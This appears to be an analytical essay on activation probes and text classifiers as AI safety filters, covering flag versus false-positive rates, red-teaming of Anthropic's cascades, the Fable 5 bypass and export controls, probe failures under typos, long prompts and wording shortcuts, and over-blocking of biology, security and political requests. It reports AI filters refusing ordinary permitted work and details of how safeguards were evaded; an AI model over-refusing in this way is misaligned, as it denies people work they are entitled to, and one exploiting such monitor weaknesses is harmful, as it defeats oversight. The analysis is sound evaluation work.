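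The table compares the four systems. Compute use is relative to the first system, and the last column gives the share of live queries each system would refuse.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Flag rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
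| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's flag rate was 0.05% in the shadow deployment, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 for its first version of these classifiers. But the exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe both flagged less than the final system, so the clear benefit of adding the probe was lower compute use. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

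The third column of the table comes from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard so that its developer can fix it. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get the final system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as a technique that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours to find. No technique got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

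One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. If attempts were independent and the final system were only as strong as the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The result is good evidence that the final system is hard to defeat, but weak evidence that the probe made it harder. Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses. Expert testers outside the programme found techniques that worked across the questions against the cascade without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

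### A flag rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused. Calculating a false positive rate would require knowing which of those refusals were wrong.

Suppose again that a filter flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, a flag rate of 0.05%. If 95 of the flags are correct, the false positive rate is 0.049% and precision is 1.9%. If instead the traffic contains 4,000 harmful exchanges and the filter catches 3,800 of them, the false positive rate is 0.012% and precision is 76%.

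When harm is rare, the flag rate sets a ceiling on the false positive rate, because wrong flags cannot outnumber flags. It doesn't show how many harmful queries the system misses, since a program that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same flag rate as Anthropic's system. Cunningham and colleagues correctly define their live figure as the proportion of queries refused, but their introduction also refers to reduced "false positive rates". The flag rate and the false positive rate are close only if nearly all of the flagged queries were harmless.

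It also matters whether the rate is measured per query or per person. At 0.05% per query, a person who sends 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once if flags fell at random. In practice, flags will fall mostly on people whose work is close to the forbidden subject, such as chemists, and hardly ever on anyone else.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a large language model for classification. With invented thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, for example, it would pass a prompt that scores 0.1, flag one that scores 0.97, and send one that scores 0.6 to the large model. The researchers first placed the thresholds at equal distances from a central value, then let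 them vary independently, which allows for false flags and misses doing different amounts of harm.

The text classifier contributes to every block in Anthropic's system, but Google DeepMind's cascade can block a prompt on a high probe score alone. A harmless prompt with a very high score is therefore blocked without a second check.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on prompts with very high or very low scores. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These comparisons are tentative because the error ranges of most settings overlap. The 8% comes from test sets with many attacks and hard negatives, and the share on live traffic could be quite different.

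The researchers mention neither the cascade nor a live flag rate when they discuss the cyberattack probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini, so the 8% from the experiment may not apply to the system that Gemini's users meet. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research papers, remarked on how similar the two companies' independently developed designs were.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity probes

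Anthropic has since confirmed that it uses more probes. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for cybersecurity when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cyber Security News, a trade publication, reported that there were six. The probes initially helped Anthropic's staff identify and respond to misuse. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company might also start blocking traffic in real time, and that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

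*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Partly as a result, the company expanded its "classifiers and probes" to cover techniques typical of the most dangerous accounts. By June, its most capable models were automatically blocking requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, in real time. It is unclear from the paper whether the blocking used probes.

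Anthropic answered the question for one model six days later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use. It passes suspicious traffic to a text classifier, which decides "in combination with the initial probe's verdict" whether to block it. So where Anthropic's blog posts mention only "safety classifiers," they are describing a cascade that starts with a probe, at least for cybersecurity at launch.

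### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block |
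| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do this work. The safety margin largely coincides with the low-risk group and extends into the benign one. Anthropic considers most requests in the margin harmless and would prefer to allow them, but it blocks them because a dangerous request can look safer than it is, by accident or because somebody has disguised it. With a wide margin, such a request has to look much safer to get through.

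An operator can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier to treat borderline examples as harmful. Either way, the operator chooses to accept more false positives, unlike those that result from the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic describes an adjustable boundary but does not specify the method.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, described the company's approach as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic also said it had prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would work on their precision afterwards. A more precise classifier needs less of a margin but takes longer to build, so the earlier release meant more false flags for users.

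Most flagged requests fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5 also had filters for other subjects, such as biology.

In return, Anthropic got a model that was much harder to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. The filter also flagged 407 of 410 runs of a benchmark for exploiting browser vulnerabilities, but took 27 turns on average to do so. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute still got answers to single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours. None of these tests separates the effect of the wide margin from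 that of better training data.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

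Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In the company's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had obtained routine defensive work within the safety margin, which the filter blocks only out of caution, but had not reached the dangerous capabilities behind it.

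If so, the margin worked as a buffer. But it also helped cause the incident, because a filter with a narrower margin might have allowed the same work openly, with no need for a bypass.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't tell how many programmers it affects.

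The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. An operator in this position has a strong incentive to keep thresholds low, because one publicised miss can take a product off the market for weeks, while thousands of false flags lead to complaints.

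In its account of the episode, Anthropic calls the filters "classifiers" and describes them as "smaller automated AI systems", but does not mention probes. The system card shows that the cyber filter included a probe at launch, but Anthropic has not said whether the new classifier of late June replaced the probe, the text classifier or both. The additional false flags on coding work are therefore evidence about a filter that had a probe at launch, not about probes in particular.

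Complaints had some effect. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

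That reduction reflects a change in Anthropic's rules as well as any improvement in the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities at all access levels. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one for Claude Opus 5, another current model. Anthropic also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but defined them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". In June, it had applied the term to harmless requests that it blocked on purpose. Under the September definition, an operator could leave such requests out of the count.

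## Where probes make mistakes

A safety margin explains only some of the harmless requests that a filter blocks. Others are classifier mistakes, and the number of mistakes found in testing depends heavily on where the test examples come from. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that classified more than 98% of familiar examples correctly. The same probes caught at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection not used to train them, and one probe caught none.

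### High scores on familiar data

Papers on probes often sum up accuracy in a single F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful items caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the plain average of the two is 55%.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. The 83%, on BeaverTails, combines a precision of 84.1% with a recall of 81.4%, so the probe missed almost one harmful item in five, and about one in six of its flags was wrong. The 99% is on WildJailbreak, which contains both plain and disguised requests, but the researchers used only the plain ones. On all three benchmarks, the test examples came from the same source as the training examples.

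F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. If half of the BeaverTails test items were harmful, the probe's precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of about 15%. With the same error rates on traffic where one item in 1,000 is harmful, precision would fall to 0.5% and F1 to 1%. F1 can be used to rank classifiers on a single benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how often a filter would be wrong in use.

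In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with text classifiers more systematically. They fitted a linear probe to every layer of a model, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero, and kept only the activation numbers with the largest weights. A small neural network then combined these numbers from all layers, giving more influence to layers whose probes had done well. On one small Llama model, 571 of the 32,706 available numbers gave an average F1 of 84.0%, compared with 85.7% for all of them.

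Across seven benchmarks and four models, these probes averaged between 85.6% and 86.7%. Other developers' text classifiers, built from the same four models, averaged between 70.7% and 83.4%. But the probes had trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks, while the text classifiers were tested as released. Benchmarks define harmful content differently, so some of the probes' lead may come from having learned how each benchmark labels content, much as the Iris Cyber Probe had trained on verdicts from the judge that labelled its test set. Even so, the text classifiers built from Qwen models beat the probes on two of the seven benchmarks.

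Jiao and colleagues also tested the probes on one benchmark not used in training, a collection of reasoning that language models wrote in response to harmful prompts. The probes scored higher there too, by an average of 11.2 points for the largest model. This is better evidence than the results on the seven familiar benchmarks, but every prompt behind the collection was harmful, so it is little help in judging how often the probes wrongly flag ordinary requests.

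### Long inputs and conversations that turn harmful

A distribution shift is a difference between a probe's training data and the data it is used on. Kramár and colleagues tested several shifts that Google DeepMind expected in Gemini's traffic. They made long attacks by placing short harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories. They also had models write conversations that begin innocently and become attacks over several turns, and security conversations that develop similarly but stay harmless.

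The table gives the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts as text. The training data for these probes included multi-turn conversations but no long prompts. The researchers set the probes' thresholds using only short prompts.

| Test set | Linear probe, plain average | Attention probe | Rolling-mean probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
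| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

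The linear probe looks usable on short prompts but misses nearly every attack in long ones, so an operator who tested only short prompts would not discover the failure. The rolling-mean probe solves most of this problem by taking the highest score of any short window.

The rolling-mean probe does not solve the problem of conversations that turn harmful gradually. It missed about three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though it had trained on examples of both. Another version of the linear probe, which took the highest value of a running average, missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. The percentages for harmless conversations are rough because the test set probably had only 61 of them, as all of these percentages are multiples of 1/61.

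Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more of the multi-turn attacks than the rolling-mean probe, but it flagged about twice as many of the harmless security questions that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly.

### Holding out whole datasets

Most evaluations mix examples from several datasets and set some aside for testing, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a probe's scores, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful content, attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email.

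Fomin first tested a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, training it on four fifths of the mixture of datasets and testing it on the rest. He then held out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, which means it ranked 8.8% of pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt wrongly, up from 0.4%. Across four models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

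Results for single datasets varied much more. One dataset consists of ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. A probe trained on some of these emails flagged 0.8% of the others, while a probe trained on none of them flagged 17.4%. On a dataset of prompt injections, the Llama probe caught 98.9% without having trained on it, but a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. A probe that does well on several unfamiliar datasets may therefore still do badly on another.

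The way researchers assemble such collections may explain the drop. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising a prompt's source. A separate classifier could identify the source from the activations 89% of the time. But the drop also appeared on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. None of the seven standard remedies he tried came close to eliminating it.

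More varied training data seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained each of their probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, their two probes caught 8% and 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and 15% and 42% of those in another collection, AdvBench. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 43% of the requests in HarmBench and 91% of those in AdvBench. The two studies used different classifiers and training methods, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

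Text classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar data. In Fomin's comparison, one commercial detector of prompt injections missed every plain request for harmful content, and another flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect harmful content in text, caught 97% of the plain harmful requests, compared with 65% for the probe at a similar false positive rate. The probe did better on prompt injections, catching 53% compared with Llama Guard's 27%. Plain requests are closer to what a content filter has to handle, so this comparison favours the text classifier for content moderation.

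*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports a partial remedy. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to sort the message into one of two classes, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of the instruction. This did not change the model's answer to the user. On datasets left out of training, AUROC rose by an average of 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that already scored highly. For Llama and Gemma, the meaningless class names "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign". The gain evidently comes from asking for a classification. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

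All of these tests concern unfamiliar text, not opponents, but determined users can sometimes evade probes as well.

### Topic, wording and format in place of intent

Training adjusts a probe to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, using any difference in their activations. If all the harmful examples share a topic or phrasing and the harmless ones don't, the probe can separate them by that topic or phrasing just as accurately as by intent.

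Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the request has a harmful purpose and 0 if not. The second is 2 if the request begins with "How to" and 0 if not. In the training data, every harmful request begins with "How to" and no harmless one does. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so if both weights start at zero, the weight for wording grows twice as fast as the weight for purpose. Training might end with weights of 1.2 and 2.4 and a bias of −3.

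| Request | In the training data? | Activation | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, "How to" | Yes | (1, 2) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Harmless, other wording | Yes | (0, 0) | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, "How to" | No | (0, 2) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Harmful, other wording | No | (1, 0) | −1.8 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this probe makes no mistakes on its training data but misclassifies both new kinds of request. Testing it on more examples of the familiar kinds would not reveal the problem. Adding hard negatives to the training data, in this case harmless "How to" requests, would reduce it.

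Wang and colleagues tested real probes for this effect by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of the innocent versions. When GPT-4o then reworded the innocent requests, the probes correctly passed between 83% and 100% of them. The rewording had not changed the meaning, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false flags.

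Probes also had false positive rates between 40% and 80% on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar data. Probes on a model's first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words of a sentence, reached 94% to 98%. High scores on those datasets evidently require little understanding of a request.

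These experiments tested probes trained under unfavourable conditions. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 examples per dataset, and their harmless training examples were general questions and instructions, none deliberately written to resemble harmful requests. Training therefore did not penalise a probe for reacting to the form of a request. The experiments show what a probe learns from such data, but they do not show that activations lack better information.

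The models themselves classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. Fomin's results agree for plain harmful requests. The same Llama model caught 86% of these when asked directly, while its probe caught 70%. The probe did better on prompt injections hidden in other material, catching 67% compared with 7% for the direct question. A probe can therefore miss content the model can recognise, or catch content the model fails to report.

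Production probes are trained on much broader data but can still make similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and text classifiers to the same refusal rate on general conversations, yet the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe may have relied more on scientific topics or vocabulary, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

A probe that relies on wording will also miss harm that has no typical wording. *AERIC* (2026) describes probes trained mainly on openly harmful text and tested on harm that depends on context, such as polite but dangerous advice. On DiaSafety, a set of chatbot replies whose safety depends on the preceding conversation, AUROC was about 0.71 with one model and 0.72 with another, which means the probes wrongly ranked more than a quarter of the pairs of safe and unsafe replies. On a set of harmful advice, they reached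 0.86 and 0.83. The best text classifiers scored 0.69 on DiaSafety and 0.82 on the advice set, so this kind of harm is difficult for both approaches.

### Who bears the errors

False flags seem to fall mostly on people who work near a forbidden subject, and the best evidence for this concerns security specialists. Google DeepMind's rolling-mean probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. The ratio was even higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the problem is not limited to probes. Chemists and biologists probably face a similar problem, given Anthropic's finding about scientific requests.

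An overall error rate hides such differences. If one harmless request in a hundred is a security question, these questions raise the rolling-mean probe's overall false positive rate from 0.7% to 0.76%. The operator would barely notice the change, even though the probe would flag about one in fifteen of these questions.

These figures compare types of request, not groups of people. Researchers wrote or selected the security questions as difficult test cases, so a security specialist's everyday questions may be easier to classify. To measure error rates by profession, an operator would have to know or estimate who sent each request.

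The way people write may also affect how well a probe works. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a few typing errors per message reduced the share of malicious prompts that a probe caught by 12 percentage points. The probe used the activation of a single token near the end of the message. For some kinds of error, the detection rate fell less in probes that combined many tokens. The errors mostly caused misses rather than false alarms, so the result does not suggest that a filter would block careless typists more often. David and colleagues did not compare groups of users.

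Unequal errors are well documented in older text classifiers. Sap, Card and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The training labels were part of the cause. Human labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

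A probe could acquire the same bias, because it also learns from labels that people or other classifiers supply. Activations might make this easier, since they can reflect a user's gender or occupation. If such a characteristic correlates with the "harmful" label in the training data, a probe can use it just as it uses wording.

The probe studies discussed here do not show whether this happens in practice. *Safety Beyond the Interface* warns that probes could lead to disproportionate moderation of "certain linguistic styles", and Jiao and colleagues write that their method could inherit biases from the underlying model, but neither paper measures the effect. Wang and colleagues used mainly English data, which they mention as a limitation. Their results on unfamiliar phrasing give reason to expect higher error rates in languages and dialects that are rare in the training data, but they do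 not show how much higher, or whether the additional errors would be misses or false flags.

A direct test would use harmless and harmful messages, each written in several languages or dialects with the same meaning. With the threshold fixed, the tester could compare how often the probe flags messages in each language or dialect. The test would not require information about real users, so an outside auditor with access to the filter could also run it.

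### What the original activations add

*Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that text classifiers are at a disadvantage because they have no access to what happens inside the model. If so, a probe should be able to avoid mistakes that no text classifier could. In October, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*

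The researchers' monitors predicted whether an outside influence had changed a model's decision; they did not filter content. In one task, the model judged whether the person telling an anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at a preferred verdict. In the other, it decided whether to accept a proposed change to a program whose notes contained an injected instruction to accept. The researchers also ran each case without the hint or the injected instruction, so they knew whether the decision had changed.

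The monitors were more elaborate than ordinary probes. Each was a set of small additional weights throughout the model that switched on only after the conversation ended. It then used the conversation's activations to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's decision.

For comparison, the researchers trained other monitors on activations from altered copies of the same conversations. They paraphrased the text in one copy, put the whole conversation into a single message in another, and added an instruction at the start of a third. The model computes different activations for each copy, but every monitor had to predict what happened in the original conversation.

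On the anecdotes, monitors using the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for monitors using the copies that kept the original wording and 0.87 to 0.91 for those using paraphrases. The original activations were consistently better than the best alternative, but by at most 0.014. They helped more when paraphrasing alone would have changed how the model responded to the hint.

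A content filter probably has even less to gain from the original activations, because the harmfulness of a request depends mainly on its text and context, whereas a hint's effect on a decision is a fact about the model. Oldfield and colleagues did not test this, and a simple probe might behave differently from their monitors. But their results weaken the argument that probes can use important evidence that is missing from the text. The better-supported reasons for using a probe are that it takes little compute and makes different mistakes from a text classifier.

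## Choosing what to filter, and the risk of filtering too much

A probe learns to flag whatever its training labels mark as harmful. The same training program can produce a probe that flags instructions for making nerve agents or one that flags criticism of a government, depending on the labels. Whoever writes the labeling policy therefore decides what the filter suppresses, and error rates measure only how closely the probe follows that policy.

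A crude probe for a new category takes little work to train. Khatri trained one to detect toxic comments, using 1,400 labelled examples and the activations of GPT-2, a small, old language model. Each training run took about four minutes on a laptop. The probe ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the layer. Khatri presents it as a demonstration of the software and says it is not a usable toxicity detector.

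### Low cost and the spread of filters

One reason to expect filters to spread to more subjects is that adding a probe takes little computation. Once an operator reads a model's activations for one purpose, another probe needs only its own weights and a little arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie et al. tested probes that performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Khatri ran eight small neural networks as probes in a step of GPT-2's generation on a laptop, which added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time it takes to generate one. The share could be larger on graphics processors, which generate tokens much faster. An operator that has built a weapons filter could still add probes for profanity, medical advice or politics with little extra computation.

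A probe requires labelled data and human work as well as computation. Reflection AI used more than a million labelled chunks to train its cyber probe, and the probe's performance was still improving at that point. Language models can do most of the labelling, but somebody has to write the policy, find the borderline cases and check the results.

Each new category also adds false positives. If ten filters each independently flag 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag about 1%. In a cascade, new categories can also increase the traffic that the first stage passes on. The probe in Anthropic's system sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. Ten independent probes that each sent 5.5% would together send 43%, nearly eight times as much.

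In one respect, text classifiers can be even easier than probes to extend to new subjects. An operator that already pays for a language model to judge every request against a written policy can add a category by adding a paragraph to that policy, without labelled examples or training. Probes instead lower the cost of screening all traffic.

Anthropic's filters first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company added cybersecurity probes in February 2026 and launched Fable 5 in June with filters for nearly all of biology and for some work on AI development. It said it added the cyber and biology filters because its models had become more capable, so cost does not seem to be the main reason for the expansion. By September, after complaints, it had relaxed both sets of filters.

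Complaints and lost customers limit how much a provider filters only if users notice the filter and can go elsewhere. If a government requires every provider to filter the same subject, users can't avoid the filter by switching providers.

### Fable 5's cybersecurity policy

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, by whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer. It says that prohibited uses, such as malware development, attacks on power or water systems, and techniques for hiding from antivirus software, help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, but prohibits them because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

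High-risk dual use covers much of security professionals' everyday work. The benign group is broader than its name might suggest and includes taking malware apart to see how it works. Fraud, cheating in games and automated copying of websites are outside the cyber policy, though other Anthropic classifiers cover some of these.

Two of the boundaries depend on facts that a request may not contain. A hired tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words, and the difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. The model's activations are computed from the text, so they provide no better evidence of permission than the text does. Anthropic therefore planned to block the whole high-risk group until it had better ways to give access only to known legitimate users.

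The other boundary concerns searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and classes the rest as low-risk. A request can therefore move from blocked to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. A probe with fixed weights would still classify the request the same way, so Anthropic would have to relabel its examples and retrain the probe to match its policy.

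### The biology block

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the filter, and says Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter flagged the word "cancer", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The article also lists bug reports from other users, including one whose request for help with a résumé for a security job was refused.

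Silicon Canals reported blocks on questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. It also quoted a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, who saw the filter react in new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the only input was "Hello". According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can cause a block. This may explain the "Hello" case, since a disease modeller's files may well have contained text that triggered the filter.

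Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company chose a broad filter. Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests indicated that it could give a weapon maker abilities not available elsewhere. Dangerous and beneficial research can also look alike, and Anthropic expected skilled attackers to exploit this. For example, producing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic knew that the broad filter would frustrate legitimate users, but a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

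*anthropic please dont ruin bio* (2026), a biologist's essay, disputes this reasoning. It argues that every technology has harmful uses, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. The essay also argues that slow experiments, not a shortage of thinking, hold back biological research. If so, that weakens both the case for filtering and the essay's case against it, because Fable 5 would be less useful to a weapon maker and researchers would lose less when they have to use an older model.

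In September, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reported on a collection of misuse cases that Anthropic had published. Such cases support having a biology filter, but they don't show that it has to cover questions about protein.

Anthropic narrowed the filter in early August, after spending several weeks rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses, consulting experts, producing new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the requests that the filter diverted at launch were harmless. The update also suggests that adding a good filter for a new subject takes considerable work.

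The change helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The help page gives the same advice for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

The help page also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. If Anthropic counts errors in biology as it did for its cyber filter that month, a blocked request to design a drug is not a false positive, because the company intends to block it. The error rate could therefore be low even if the policy shut out a whole profession.

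### Political censorship

China is the clearest example of a government deciding what AI filters must cover. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and the second includes "harming the national image". The list also includes promotion of terrorism, discrimination, breach of privacy and disclosure of other people's trade secrets.

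The standard requires providers to detect such content in users' messages with "keywords, classification models, and other means". Providers must suspend service to users who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and must announce this rule in advance. An appendix on testing describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, along with a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so on paper the standard also guards against filtering too much.

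*Cybersecurity technology*, a retailer's catalogue entry, lists the standard as recommended, which in Chinese practice means that it is not binding by itself. But providers have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the filing and registration of AI services. In its introduction, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, given the competition in the Chinese AI industry. The standard does not mention activation probes, but they would seem to fit its definition of a classification model as a machine learning model that assigns input data to categories.

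In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and measured how often models refused them. The requests came in sets of three, identical except for the names of the cities and the government, which were Chinese, foreign or fictional. Four models developed in China refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign country and 29% of those about a fictional place. Four American models refused 23%, 0% and 0.3%, respectively.

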